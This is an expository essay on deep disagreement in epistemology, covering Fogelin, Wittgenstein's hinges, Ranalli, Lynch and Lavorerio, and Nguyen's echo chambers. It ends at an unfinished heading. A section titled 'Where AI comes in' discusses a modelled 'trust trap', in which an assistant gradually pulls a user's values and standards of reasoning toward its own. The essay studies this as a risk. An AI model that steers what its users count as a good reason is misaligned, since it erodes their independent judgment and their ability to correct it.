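# Deep disagreement and the loss of shared standards of reasoning when AI shapes what counts as a good reason

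## What does it mean to share standards of reasoning, or to lack them?

People who disagree usually still agree on what would show one of them to be wrong. In a deep disagreement, they also differ over what counts as evidence for the disputed claim, which sources are reliable or what makes an argument good. The topic belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. It took its present shape in 1985, when the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that reason cannot settle some disputes of this kind.

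*What is Deep Disagreement?* (Ranalli, 2018) gives an example of an ordinary dispute. Johnny and Maria have finished dinner, and he thinks the total is $20 while she thinks it is $22. Maria can show Johnny the bill, he sees the figure he had missed, and he changes his mind. Neither has to argue that a restaurant bill is a good guide to what a meal cost.

Suppose Johnny will not accept the bill. If he thinks this restaurant pads its bills, they can still ask for the menu and add up the prices. But suppose he trusts his own memory over anything on paper, whatever the subject. Then he would reject the menu and tomorrow's card statement as well as the bill. They are still arguing about two dollars, but none of the evidence Maria finds convincing would count for him.

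Few people are like this Johnny. Ranalli's serious case involves Henry, an Evangelical Christian who reads the Bible literally and believes that the Earth is at most 6,000 years old, and his atheist neighbour Richard, who relies on geology and evolutionary biology. Both offer reasons, but Henry tells Richard that his denial of scripture is unjustified, and Richard says the same of Henry's denial of geology. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine describes a similar pair who soon disagree about whether scientific institutions deserve trust and whether carbon-dating is reliable.

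### Facts, values, sources and standards

Two parents who cannot agree about vaccinating their child might disagree about any of four things. They might disagree about a fact, such as how often the vaccine causes a serious reaction. They might accept the same figure but differ in their values, such as how much risk to their own child they should accept for the sake of other people's children. They might trust different sources, with one believing the public health agency and the other a doctor who campaigns against the vaccine. Or they might differ in their epistemic standards, with one thinking that a trial with thousands of children outweighs any number of personal stories, and the other that a mother who watched her child fall ill after the injection knows something no trial can overturn.

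An epistemic standard is a rule or habit, stated or not, that people use to judge what counts as evidence, a reliable source or a good argument. An epistemic principle is such a standard stated as a general claim, such as "memory is reliable" or "scripture outranks observation". Some philosophers, following Wittgenstein, trace deep disagreements to "hinges", commitments that people hold fixed so that they can doubt anything else or give reasons for it.

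Distrust of a source can look just like a difference in standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Disagreement* (2018) gives Alvin Goldman's list of five things a novice can use to decide which experts to believe: the arguments the experts offer, how many other experts agree with them, how those who assess experts rate them (including through formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Parents who accept something like this list can use it to argue about whether to trust the health agency. They can look up its past predictions, or find out who pays the campaigning doctor. If one parent thinks medical training makes people worse judges of illness, and so counts credentials against an expert, they no longer agree on the list and their disagreement is harder to resolve.

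In practice the four are hard to separate. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, C. Thi Nguyen admits that a group that favours conversion therapy for gay people loses all credibility with him on social and moral questions. Whom he trusts on those questions therefore depends on his values. Most of what anyone takes to be a fact depends in turn on trust. Nguyen's example is climate change, where even someone who had collected core samples in the Arctic would need statisticians, chemists and programmers to interpret them. So people may well misidentify what they disagree about.

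### One standard, many beliefs

Barker (2023), in *Deep Disagreement, Epistemic Norms, and Epistemic Self-trust*, gives an example of how much a single standard of reasoning can affect what someone believes. Tessa and Connie are colleagues who disagree about whether someone created Covid-19 in a laboratory. (The example does not depend on who is right.) Connie grew up in a closed religious community and later joined online conspiracy groups, which left her preferring explanations in which someone intended the event. Barker states this preference as a norm. Roughly, if an event would be unlikely unless one of two rival explanations were true, and only one of them makes the event intentional, she should believe the intentional one. Tessa's norm is to believe whichever explanation independent evidence makes more likely, and she gives more weight to the majority of scientists than to a few dissenters.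 They disagree even though each follows her own norm competently.

Connie's norm applies beyond viruses, to stock market crashes, lost elections and even a colleague's failure to say good morning. If she should give it up, she should also revise every disputed belief she holds because of it, unless another norm supports that belief. Barker calls this principle Total Revision, and uses it to show how much everyone in a deep disagreement would lose if they all had to give way.

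Barker applies the example only to beliefs, but it extends easily to values. Someone who thinks of an epidemic as something people did will look for culprits, see secrecy as the main danger and admire whoever exposes it. If Connie lost her preference for intentional explanations, much of her anger would have no target. She might come to care more about hospital beds than about investigations, even if nobody had said anything to her about values.

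Barker also holds that people can be in a deep disagreement without realising it, because they can follow a norm in practice without holding it as a belief. Connie may never have put hers into words. It seems to follow that a person's standards could change without the person noticing anything except that many things now look different.

### Heated, persistent and peer disagreements

Deep disagreements are often bitter, but bitterness is not what makes them deep. Lavorerio, in *Cognitive peerhood, epistemic disdain, and affective polarisation*, describes the preacher Jed Smock, who toured American campuses in the 1970s and drew student hecklers. He called them fornicators and drunkards, and they called him crazy and an egomaniac. The students wanted an argument for the authority of the Bible, while Smock thought that people who did not know the Bible were in no position to reason against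 it. Lavorerio calls each side's low opinion of the other's mind "epistemic disdain", and she argues that deep disagreement pushes people towards it even when they act in good faith. She does not make disdain part of the definition of deep disagreement, though. A campaigner against vaccines, for example, can regard a vaccine scientist as competent and sincere.

People whose standards are much the same also have plenty of hostile quarrels. Almagro (2024), in *Deep disagreement and deep conflict*, distinguishes the two conditions and argues that most political argument today is fruitless because of deep conflict rather than deep disagreement. Definitions alone cannot establish how common each condition is, but Almagro is right to warn against calling every hostile argument deep.

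A disagreement can also last a long time without being deep. The Stanford entry gives the example of a brother and sister who remember the family piano in different rooms. If no photograph survives, they may never settle the question, but both know that a photograph would settle it. Ranalli makes the converse point that deep disagreements tend to persist, but that this doesn't show they are irresolvable, which would need a separate argument.

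The brother and sister are also what epistemologists call peers, meaning that they are equally well placed to get the answer right. Most philosophical work on disagreement is about peers, and the standard case, from David Christensen, is another restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share, and one gets $43 and the other $45. On the Equal Weight View, each should now think the two answers about equally likely. Similarly, on this view, if one peer's confidence in a claim is 0.7 and the other's is 0.3, and they have nothing else to go on, both should move to 0.5. Defenders of the rival Steadfast View say that it can be rational for a peer to keep their original confidence.

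The Equal Weight View also requires that a person's grounds for dismissing a peer be independent of the disagreement itself. The diners can meet this condition by asking who has had more wine or who checked the sum twice. Henry and Richard would find it much harder to identify independent grounds. Richard will judge Henry's record by how often Henry has been right about rocks and fossils, but Henry thinks Richard has been wrong about those all along. Lavorerio reports that Harvey Siegel, Duncan Pritchard and Klemens Kappel all doubt, for different reasons, that people in a deep disagreement can be peers or see each other as peers, while Martin Kusch thinks some can. She suggests splitting the notion of a peer. It is hard to imagine the parties sharing their evidence when they dispute what evidence is, but each can still consider the other equally intelligent and fair-minded.

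### Three ways a community can be closed

Whole communities can shut out the views of others, and what might open them up depends on how they do it. Some are what Nguyen calls epistemic bubbles, networks that leave out relevant voices, often by accident, as when people pick their friends for company and then rely on them for news. A man whose friends were all excellent professors of aesthetics would hear a lot about opera but might miss that his country was sliding into fascism. He has nothing against the people he isn't hearing from, so hearing from them may be enough to fill the gap.

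What looks like a lack of shared standards may instead be a failure to understand. *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance* (2024) points out how much shared background people need to understand even "There is milk in the fridge", which can mean that there is enough for a coffee or that nobody has wiped up the spill. People in a bubble often lack the background they need to understand what outsiders say, but patience can fix the resulting misunderstanding.

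In an echo chamber, as Nguyen uses the term, members may hear outsiders but distrust them. He builds on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of the American talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose constant attacks on the mainstream media gave his listeners a reason to discount it in advance. Criticism from outside can then strengthen the belief it attacks. In the Pizzagate affair, members of an online forum believed that a pizza restaurant was the site of a child trafficking ring. One of them, Edgar Welch, went in with a rifle, found no children and gave himself up. The forum concluded that he was a paid actor. Nguyen therefore argues that studies showing that partisans of both sides visit the same news sites are evidence against bubbles but don't settle whether echo chambers exist.

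People may leave an echo chamber when they come to trust someone outside it. Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father groomed him to lead the movement, was a star of white nationalist radio in his teens. At college, a Jewish student named Matthew Stevenson began inviting him to Shabbat dinners and slowly earned his trust. Black left the movement and spent years rebuilding his view of the world. This is one case, and Nguyen grants that nobody yet knows how to build such trust reliably.

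A community could also listen to outsiders, think them honest, and still consider everything they say irrelevant to the question. Imagine a village that settles questions about the distant past by scripture alone. A geologist has lived there for years, and her neighbours trust her. They believe her when she describes the layers in the cliff, but they do not think the layers have anything to do with the age of the world. If their standards made every reason an outsider could offer irrelevant in this way, the village would be closed at the level of standards. Showing the villagers more cliffs would not help, because they would consider those irrelevant too. Winning their trust would not help either, because they already trust the geologist's description of the layers.

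The border with echo chambers is not sharp, since Nguyen says that an echo chamber changes which sources its members regard as proper evidence. But those members mostly reason by rules that outsiders share, such as discounting liars and believing people whose predictions come true. Nguyen remarks that much the same suspicions would have served an anti-Nazi well in Germany as the Nazis rose. The members are mistaken about who the liars are, and a friendship with one of the supposed liars can correct this. The villagers are not making that mistake. Nguyen's most drastic remedy is for a person to suspend all their beliefs and collect them afresh, giving every source an equal hearing. Even that would not obviously change the villagers' minds, because a villager who did it but kept the rule about scripture would end up with the same beliefs about the past.

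The village is an invented, extreme case. Real communities probably leave more room to argue from reasons they already accept. Smock, for example, might have had to answer a student who knew the Bible better than he did. A villager might also come to judge as the geologist does out of affection for her, but then affection would have changed his mind, rather than anything he already recognised as a reason.

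### Where AI comes in

An alignment target is what an AI system's builders intend it to serve, such as people's preferences, values or considered judgments. The choice of target matters because these can conflict, as when someone's preferences at midnight go against what they would judge best in the morning. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses a longer list of candidates from Iason Gabriel, which also includes instructions, intentions and interests. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes a "moral graph", a record of which of two values counts as wiser in a given situation, built from the contributions of a set of users.

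All of these targets depend on people, who change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that most alignment work treats preferences as fixed and external to the system, although the system helps form them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a version of this mathematically. Each user has values V, and the user's assistant keeps an estimate of them, M. At every step, M moves some way towards V, while the assistant's influence pulls V towards M by an amount α(M − V). The probability that the user relies on the assistant is exp(−γ‖V − M‖²), where γ sets how fast reliance drops as the two move apart. The formula does not include how well either V or M fits the surrounding world. A user and an assistant can therefore drift away from their surroundings together while the user relies on the assistant as much as ever,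 which Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero call a trust trap.

The trap has been modelled, not measured, and it arises because the model makes reliance depend on agreement alone. The model is also about values. It has a separate term for how users learn from their surroundings and correct themselves, which assumes that people can still recognise a bad result as a reason to change course. If an assistant also altered what its users count as a reason, they might lose some of that ability.

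AI raises the question of what happens when a system helps form the standards by which people judge it. Kanwal and Tran ask that changes in people's preferences stay "reflectively endorsed" and "epistemically grounded". But anyone who checks for either, including a user who looks back and approves, has to use some standard, and the system may have helped form that standard too.

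## What makes a disagreement deep?

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, a reprint of his 1985 essay, Fogelin (2005) leads up to deep disagreement with an example of two people running errands. One says he is taking this road because he wants to pick up the fish last. The other says they should go to the supermarket last, or the ice cream will melt. The first answers that the traffic that way is terrible at this hour, but has no reply when the other points out that it is Saturday.

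Fogelin asks how such an argument is possible, and answers that the two of them already agree about a great deal. They know where the shops are, and both prefer fresh fish to stinking fish. "Today is Saturday" counts as a reason only because of this unstated agreement. He calls an exchange normal when the parties broadly share their beliefs and preferences and also share procedures for resolving disagreements. Two baseball fans who disagree about whether Rod Carew or George Brett hit more triples last year can look it up. The record book may contain a mistake, and one of them might be able to prove it. But a fan who asked why anyone should trust record books at all would only puzzle the other, since people who argue about past seasons take the books' reliability for granted.

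The words people use to criticise each other's reasoning depend on the same background. To call a man pig-headed is to accuse him of keeping his view despite reasons that ought to convince him, given what he already believes and how he reasons when he has less at stake. Anyone who calls him biased must be ready to show which facts he has suppressed. So Richard, the atheist, can fairly call his creationist neighbour Henry pig-headed for dismissing a verse that Henry treats as decisive. The charge is much weaker if Henry is ignoring fossils, because he never accepted that fossils should convince him.

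Fogelin concludes that the less normal the context is, the less possible argument becomes. Without shared beliefs and preferences, people may go on saying "that proves it" or "you're just biased", but the conditions for arguing are missing. This is a stronger claim than that such arguments never end. For him, a deep disagreement comes from a clash of framework propositions, the general commitments within which people argue, and people who are consistent, careful and unprejudiced can still have one. In *Revisiting Deep Disagreement*, Turner and Wright (2005) separate the question of what argument can do from the question of whether anything else could rationally settle such a disagreement.

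Abortion is one of Fogelin's examples. People on opposite sides can agree about when a fetus has a heartbeat, when brain waves first appear and when it could survive outside the womb. They can even agree that human life is sacred. None of this settles whether the fetus has the moral status of a person. Discussing their framework propositions openly would not necessarily help the two sides make progress, because someone who believes that an immortal soul enters the fertilised egg will defend that belief by appeal to a tradition of revelation and faith. Fogelin finds a whole system of propositions, models and ways of acting that support each other behind that single proposition.

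Fogelin treats affirmative action quotas the same way. Opponents argue that quotas are unfair because they help some people who never suffered from prejudice, miss others who did, and put part of the burden on people who never gained from it. Defenders reply that the white majority directed its prejudice at black people as a group, so the claim to redress belongs to the group. Both sides might agree on all the historical and statistical facts and still disagree about whether groups can have moral claims or only individuals can. Fogelin admits he sees no way to decide.

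In an endnote he adds that people's preference scales can clash, just as their beliefs can, and that the two are connected. A passenger who liked her ice cream melted could accept every fact about the route and still see no reason to take a different one. So a change in what people value can remove common ground even if their factual beliefs stay the same.

Arroyo (2024), in *What are Deep Disagreements?*, argues that Fogelin conflates two ideas of deep disagreement. In the first, the disagreement is about an "ultimate" belief, which nobody could give a sound reason for or against. In the second, two systems of belief collide, and each party has reasons that the other cannot accept from within their own system. Arroyo's example of the second is Richard Rorty's account of Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine, who disagreed about whether Copernicus had described the heavens or only supplied a useful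 device for navigation. They also disagreed about what counted as evidence in science and how to reconcile observation with scripture. Collisions between systems come in degrees, because two systems can share more or fewer beliefs, whereas a belief is either ultimate or not.

### Hinges

Fogelin took the idea of an unargued background from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, a selection from his last writings that his editors published in 1969. Wittgenstein introduces hinges in remarks 341 to 344. He writes that our questions and doubts depend on our exempting some propositions from doubt, and that these propositions are like hinges on which the questions and doubts turn. He adds that this belongs to the logic of scientific investigation. He denies that we rely on assumptions just because we lack the time to check everything: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." In the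 last remark, which is more personal, he writes, "My life consists in my being content to accept many things."

A geologist dating a rock may wonder whether the sample is contaminated or mislabelled, but she does not wonder whether the Earth existed last week. If she doubted that, she would also have to doubt the calibration records, the label and her own memory of collecting the rock, and she would have nothing left to check the sample with. That the Earth existed last week is one of her hinges, or hinge commitments. Wittgenstein's examples include that one has two hands, that there is a brain inside one's skull, and that the table is still there when no one sees it.

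As Arroyo reconstructs the reasoning, evidence cannot justify a hinge because justifying a belief requires premises more certain than the belief itself. In normal circumstances, I am as sure that I have two hands as I am of anything I could cite to support it, so looking down at them does not count as checking.

Some of Wittgenstein's other examples are less secure. He was certain that no one had ever been on the moon, and his reason was that the physics he knew could not explain how a traveller would overcome gravity or live without an atmosphere. Astronauts landed there in the year his book came out. That hinge depended on many other beliefs about physics and engineering, and people gave it up when those beliefs changed. Philosophers who write about hinges don't all mean the same kind of thing, and it matters whether a particular hinge is like the belief that one has hands or like the belief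 that no one has been on the moon.

### The creationist and the geologist

Ranalli uses Henry and Richard to compare two theories of deep disagreement. On the hinge theory, people deeply disagree when they disagree about a hinge commitment, or about something that commits them to disagreeing about one. On the principle theory, which he draws from Michael Lynch and Klemens Kappel, they disagree, directly or indirectly, about a fundamental epistemic principle. Lynch calls a principle fundamental if nobody can show it is true without using the source it endorses. For example, anyone who tries to show that eyesight is reliable must eventually rely on eyesight. Most principles are not fundamental in this sense. Two hunters who disagree about how to tell a dog's track from a coyote's can ask an older hunter whose judgement they both trust.

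Suppose Henry and Richard are arguing about the age of a rock, but their underlying dispute is about the age of the Earth. Two other people might disagree about the rock only because one goes by its minerals and the other by where it was lying, and the answer would not affect their other beliefs. On the hinge theory, Richard holds it fixed that the Earth is very old. This entails that the Earth is not 6,000 years old, makes a worldwide conspiracy among scientists less likely, and underlies his trust in geologists' dating methods. Henry rejects the claim that the Earth is very old, so he has to reject much else too. This explains why their disagreement spreads from the rock to mountains, fossils and the honesty of universities.

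On the principle theory, Richard and Henry reach conflicting conclusions about the age of the Earth because they start from different principles. Richard's principle is that the fossil and historical record is the most reliable guide to the distant past, and Henry's is that scripture is. Each adds a premise about what his source shows. If Richard defends his principle by producing more fossils, he assumes what Henry denies, and Henry has the same problem when he quotes Genesis. Defending a source by relying on that same source is called epistemic circularity. In Lynch's version of the story, the creationist admits that inference from fossils can sometimes work but thinks that the Bible overrides it. So the parties may accept the same sources but rank them differently.

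A principle such as Henry's is plainly an epistemic standard, but an ordinary factual claim such as "The Earth is very old" can also serve as one. If a laboratory told Richard that a dinosaur bone was 4,000 years old, he would conclude that the laboratory had made a mistake. He would be using a belief about the world to decide what counts as good evidence, which is why it can be hard to separate someone's beliefs from their standards.

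### Ranalli's tests

Ranalli thinks a theory of deep disagreement should allow that Henry and Richard really disagree, and that both take themselves to be giving reasons. It should explain why their disagreement spreads and lasts. It should also identify what they disagree about and what attitude they take to it, whether belief, trust or something else. He does not require the theory to make deep disagreements irresolvable, so he drops one of Lynch's conditions, that the parties share no further principle that would settle the matter.

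The hinge theory explains well why the disagreement spreads. How well it does on the other tests depends on what hinges are. Danièle Moyal-Sharrock thinks they are rules, which are neither true nor false. If so, it is hard to see how two people could disagree about one, any more than they could about the command "Shut the door". Duncan Pritchard thinks hinges can be true or false but that people don't strictly believe them, since belief has to answer to evidence and hinges don't. If he is right, Henry and Richard are wrong to think they are offering evidence, and a defender of this view has to explain why that mistake is so common. Crispin Wright thinks people are entitled to trust their hinges without evidence. That gives them a kind of reason, but not the kind Henry and Richard think they are giving.

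The principle theory does better here. People can believe principles and argue for them, and their arguments fail to persuade because they are circular. But the theory leaves out disagreements that seem just as deep. Two people may disagree about whether persons have moral status, and their disagreement need not come from a difference over how to find out. Lynch could widen the theory to cover moral principles, but Ranalli has a further case. In it, Richard meets the philosopher George Berkeley, who believes that there is no matter, only minds and their ideas, and that God keeps ordinary things in existence by perceiving them. Richard believes none of this, so their views of the world are very different, but they share their principles. Both hold that people should settle such questions by reasoning and intuition and then weigh the results against common sense, and each thinks he has done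 so.

Ranalli concludes that both theories fall short, though he does not regard his objections as decisive. The hinge theory covers more kinds of cases, while the principle theory better matches what people think they are doing when they argue. He suggests that the principle theory may be a more specific version of the hinge theory. In *Rationally Maintaining a Worldview*, Ranalli (2020) repeats that Lynch's account is too narrow and says it should also include fundamental normative and metaphysical principles.

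Berkeley is a serious problem for a theory meant to cover every deep disagreement. He matters less to the question of what happens when people lose their shared standards of reasoning, because he and Richard still share theirs, at least the ones anyone could write down. They seem to lack a shared sense of which conclusions those standards support.

### Principles, applications and meanings

Lynch and Simard Smith later sorted deep disagreements by what the parties differ over. They argue that rational persuasion breaks down in all of them. Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind with something that counts as a reason by that person's own standards, whether or not they have noticed that it does.

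People can fail to persuade each other even when they accept the same norm, because they apply it differently. Simard Smith and Lynch take an example from Alvin Goldman in which two students follow the rule that one should believe recognised authorities unless there is evidence against them. One belongs to a religious community whose teachers are sceptical of evolution, and the other goes to a school whose teachers accept it. Both students follow the rule correctly but end up with opposite beliefs, and neither can persuade the other by quoting a teacher.

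Lynch thinks Henry and Richard disagree about a principle itself. A philosopher who doubts that past experience is any guide to the future has the same kind of disagreement with a colleague who has no such doubt, even if they have had the same education and agree about everything else.

People may also mean different things by words such as "evidence", "reason" and "belief". Simard Smith and Lynch read Fogelin's remark about whole systems this way. Some philosophers object that such people are not disagreeing, only talking past each other. Simard Smith and Lynch reply that if the differences in meaning are widespread enough, they block persuasion just as effectively. They also see some hope, because people who clarify what they mean may be able to argue normally again.

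The line between applying a norm differently and holding a different norm is not sharp. If we write one student's rule as "believe biologists" and the other's as "believe the pastor", they no longer share a rule. Simard Smith and Lynch prefer the general wording because it fits how people describe their own disagreements, though they admit that those descriptions may be wrong.

A gradual change of standards could in principle affect all three, in different ways. People would find it easiest to change how they apply a norm, since they would not have to give anything up. If a community slowly came to recognise different authorities, its members could keep their grandparents' norm of believing recognised authorities but hold very different beliefs, and asking them about their principles would reveal no change.

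People are unlikely to abandon a principle as basic as Henry's all at once, but they might narrow it one topic at a time. A believer could leave the weather to meteorologists, then disease to doctors, then the age of rocks to geologists. Each exception would seem sensible, but by the end scripture might outrank other sources on only a handful of questions. People could also come to rely less on observation in the same way, deferring to some other source on one topic after another.

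Changes in meaning would be the hardest to detect. Suppose everyone agrees that people should believe what the evidence supports, and over thirty years "evidence" comes to include how confident a speaker sounds. Everyone would still agree with the statement, so annual surveys would show no change. The definitions show only that a community could lose its old standards while still stating them in the same words. Observation is needed to establish whether this actually happens.

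### Is there a foundation to find?

The theories so far all trace deep disagreement to an underlying hinge, principle or trusted source. In *The Fundamental Model of Deep Disagreements*, Lavorerio (2021) doubts that real disputes work this way. If they did, she argues, creationists and their critics would spend most of their time arguing about the authority of the Bible, and creationists would confidently dismiss any evidence against it.

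Lavorerio tests this on a 2014 debate at the Creation Museum in Kentucky between the creationist Ken Ham and the science communicator Bill Nye. Nye spent more effort on showing how well the evidence supports evolution than on attacking the Bible. Ham reinterpreted the evidence rather than dismissing it, arguing that the fossil record, read properly, does not show that the Earth is old. Lavorerio thinks Ham would happily accept Richard's principle about the fossil record but finds an ancient Earth absurd, as Nye finds Genesis absurd.

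A public debate is weak evidence for this, because debaters choose arguments that they think will work on the audience. Lynch's creationist also gives fossils some weight, so the principle theory is consistent with his discussing them. Lavorerio has a better case in intelligent design, the view that some features of living things were designed. The biochemist Michael Behe argued in 1996 that some biological systems are "irreducibly complex", meaning that they stop working if any one part is missing. He claimed that they therefore could not have evolved from a working system with one part fewer. Like his critics, Behe looks for the best explanation of the laboratory evidence and does not argue from scripture. They agree about how the existing systems work but disagree about how convincing the proposed evolutionary precursors are.

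A clash of hinges is hard to find here. Some of Behe's critics believe in God and do not rule out a designer in principle, yet they still reject his argument, so a fixed commitment that a theory about a designer is not scientific does not seem to explain their disagreement with him. Lavorerio thinks Behe assumes something like the claim that evolution builds complex systems only by adding parts one at a time to something that already does the same job, but that this assumption is far too specific to be a hinge.

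Simard Smith and Lynch could say that the two sides share the norm of inferring the best explanation but apply it differently. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why one side finds an explanation plausible and the other finds it silly. People can have stable habits of judging explanations that they never state, such as Connie's preference for explanations on which someone intended the event. If Lavorerio is right, someone looking for a change in a community's standards should ask what its members find obvious or ridiculous, as well as which sources they say they trust.

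Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, would give up the notion altogether on methodological grounds. Philosophers can test a definition of knowledge against cases because everyone who speaks the language has some grasp of what knowledge is. Edmund Gettier, for example, refuted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief by describing cases of justified true belief that do not seem to be knowledge. But "deep disagreement" is a technical term that Fogelin introduced in 1985. Nobody had intuitions about it before then, and Melchior thinks that such intuitions cannot show one theory of it to be right and another wrong.

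Writers on deep disagreement differ in the examples they choose and in what they mean by "deep". Fogelin's main cases were abortion and affirmative action, where, as Melchior points out, the two sides plausibly share some more basic moral principles that they could appeal to. Many later writers prefer to use disputes with creationists and conspiracy theorists. Some use "deep" for disagreements about profound questions, and others for disagreements that are hard to resolve, whatever they are about.

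Melchior would rather study disputes about hinges and disputes about principles separately, and above all develop a theory of rationally irresolvable disagreement. He distinguishes two senses of "irresolvable". A disagreement is objectively irresolvable if no correct rule of rationality would bring the parties to agree, even if both followed it. It is subjectively irresolvable if the parties cannot reach agreement by following their own beliefs about rationality and evidence, because those beliefs overlap too little. This excludes mere stubbornness, since the parties are doing what they think reason requires.

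He admits that his arguments are not conclusive, and one can accept his point and still use the term. A writer can stipulate, as Fogelin did, that a disagreement is deep when it rests on a clash of hinges or basic epistemic principles, so that the parties also differ over what would settle it. Readers then know which disputes are meant, and Lavorerio's intelligent design case may turn out not to be one of them. Melchior's distinction is still worth keeping. There may be a correct rule that would lead both Henry and Richard to accept that the Earth is old, which would make their disagreement objectively resolvable. But if Henry's own beliefs about evidence lead him to reject that rule, he could reason carefully and still never use it.

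## Can people with different hinges still reason their way to agreement?

Whether Henry and Richard can reason their way to agreement depends partly on what counts as success. Ranalli gives the example of two siblings who disagree about whether their half-sister should have an equal share of their mother's estate. If one of them told her that they had resolved their disagreement but still disagreed, she would be baffled, even if she learned that each had respectable reasons.

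Ranalli distinguishes three kinds of success in a disagreement. A disagreement has a rational resolution when the same attitude to the disputed claim, whether belief, disbelief or suspended judgement, is the rational one for both parties. It has a rational response when each party has an attitude that is the rational one for them, even if the two attitudes differ. Rational persuasion requires an argument, from premises the speaker accepts, that ought to convince the listener. Lynch's version puts the emphasis on the listener, and requires the reason to count by the listener's own standards.

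The siblings might each respond rationally to what they know of their mother's wishes and still never agree. Or the evidence might make one answer the rational one for both of them, even though neither can find an argument that would persuade the other of it.

Pessimism about deep disagreement comes in three strengths. A modest pessimist denies only that the parties can rationally persuade each other. A moderate pessimist denies that their disagreement has a rational resolution, and a radical pessimist denies that either party even has a rational response to it. All three can accept that people sometimes have practical reasons to agree, as when neighbours compromise because they are tired of quarrelling.

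### The pessimist's argument

Ranalli reconstructs the case for moderate pessimism roughly as follows.

1. Deep disagreements are disagreements about hinges, or disagreements that commit the parties to one about a hinge.
2. No attitude to a hinge is rational or irrational, because nobody can have evidence or any similar reason for or against a hinge.
3. A disagreement has a rational resolution only if one attitude is the rational one for both parties.
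4. So disagreements about hinges have no rational resolution (from 2 and 3).
5. So deep disagreements have no rational resolution (from 1 and 4).

The argument is valid, and premise 3 only states what "rational resolution" means. Someone who agrees with Lavorerio about intelligent design will say that premise 1 leaves out some serious disputes, but it is true by definition of those that rest on hinges. Whether the argument is sound therefore depends mostly on premise 2. Wittgenstein seems to have accepted this premise, since he wanted to think of this kind of certainty as "beyond being justified or unjustified". If people can give reasons only because they hold their hinges fixed, it is hard to see what could count as a reason for a hinge.

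Premise 2 is also stronger than a moderate pessimist needs. If no attitude to a hinge is rational, neither party has a rational response, and radical pessimism follows. Yet philosophers have argued about hinges for centuries. G. E. Moore offered a proof that there is an external world, and Berkeley argued that there is no matter. Anyone who accepts premise 2 has to explain what these philosophers were doing if they were not giving reasons.

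### Four theories of what hinges are

If hinges are rules, as Moyal-Sharrock thinks, premise 2 follows easily, because rules are neither true nor false, and people can only have evidence for something that could be true. She describes people's attitude to their hinges as an "animal" certainty that shows in how they act. For example, someone who grabs a towel without thinking is acting with the certainty of having a body.

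This still does not explain how two people could disagree about a hinge. If one guest reaches for a falling glass and another does not, they have not disagreed about anything. Ranalli imagines Alex, who believes that a secret world organisation is behind most major events and deceives everyone about them, and Carrie, who believes there is no such organisation. If their commitments are rules, neither is mistaken. A pessimist who uses Moyal-Sharrock's theory to show that deep disagreements are irresolvable therefore also shows that there are none. Berkeley is a problem here too, since he denied that matter exists but presumably acted the same way as people who believed in it.

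Pritchard holds that nobody strictly believes a hinge. His view rests on the argument about certainty that Arroyo reconstructs, in which a reason has to be more certain than whatever it supports or casts doubt on, so people can have no reason to believe or doubt what they are most certain of. Pritchard calls their attitude to a hinge a conviction, and thinks two people with opposite convictions really do disagree.

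Ranalli rejects the step about certainty. Suppose a woman looking at a wall is sure it is red, and a friend tells her that red lights are shining on it. She should become less confident that the wall is red, even if she is less sure about the lights than she was about the wall. Ranalli also describes Jill and Jane, who become friends at university. Jill grew up in a fundamentalist commune and is convinced that God created the Earth, while Jane grew up among atheist scientists and is convinced that God did not. Both have read Pritchard and accept his theory, so each cheerfully tells the other what she is convinced of and adds that she has no rational basis for it. This sounds like an admission of irrationality, and Ranalli thinks both should give up their convictions.

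Pritchard can answer that people who realise they have no reason to think they have hands go on using them as before, and nobody thinks less of these people for it. That seems right about hands, but it is less convincing about the creation of the world, because Jill knows a sane person who is convinced that she is wrong.

Crispin Wright rejects premise 2. He calls a question and a procedure for answering it a cognitive project, such as checking the weather by looking out of the window. The procedure is legitimate only if certain conditions hold, for example that one's eyes are reliable. A hinge is a condition that a great many projects share. Asking one friend what she is thinking and another whether his tooth still hurts both depend on there being other minds. Nobody can check the most general conditions independently. For example, any test of whether there is a physical world would use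 experiences that are evidence only if there is one. Wright concludes that people have a default entitlement to trust their hinges, because without that trust they could not inquire into anything. He says this entitlement does not make a hinge more likely to be true.

Ranalli considers what this would mean for two young women. One lives on a remote island and trusts that there are spirits in the forest. She has questioned the priests and elders, studied the holy texts and visited the sacred places, but she has never been able to leave. The other comes from an equally isolated community of secular humanists, trusts that there are no spirits and has been just as inquisitive. If either gave up her trust, she would have to rebuild much of how she finds things out. Ranalli thinks that when they meet, it may be rational for both to go on as before, leaving the disagreement unresolved. Each can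 predict that the other will judge the evidence very differently, so she has little reason to regard the other as a peer.

In another of his cases, a woman of gloomy temperament distrusts induction, the practice of inferring what will happen from what has happened, though she has never looked into whether it is reliable. She still expects the sun to rise tomorrow and the trees to stay in the ground. Since she relies on induction all day, she ought to trust it, as her opponent does.

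Following Allan Hazlett, Ranalli holds that people lose their entitlement to a hinge if they acquire evidence against it or cling to it dogmatically. The islander would therefore have to stop trusting that there are spirits if the elders admitted that they had been pretending for the children's benefit. Evidence does then bear on whether there are spirits, so her hinge looks more like Wittgenstein's certainty about the moon than like the reliability of eyesight. And as long as both women keep their entitlements, what it is rational to trust seems to depend on where someone grew up, which is one way to arrive at relativism.

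Annalisa Coliva agrees that nobody can justify a hinge, but she thinks some hinges are part of what it is to be rational. The experience of seeing a tree gives someone a reason to believe the tree is there only if they assume that there is a physical world. On her view, accepting that assumption is rational because without it nobody would have perceptual reasons. Disagreements about these few, very general hinges therefore have a resolution, since both parties ought to accept what their own reasoning takes for granted.

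Coliva points out that geologists can work out a specific age for the Earth only by assuming that it has existed for a very long time. Henry could accept this and reply that he is not a geologist. He trusts his eyes and memory as much as Richard does, so it is hard to show that he has opted out of rationality and not just geology.

### Pritchard's case for optimism

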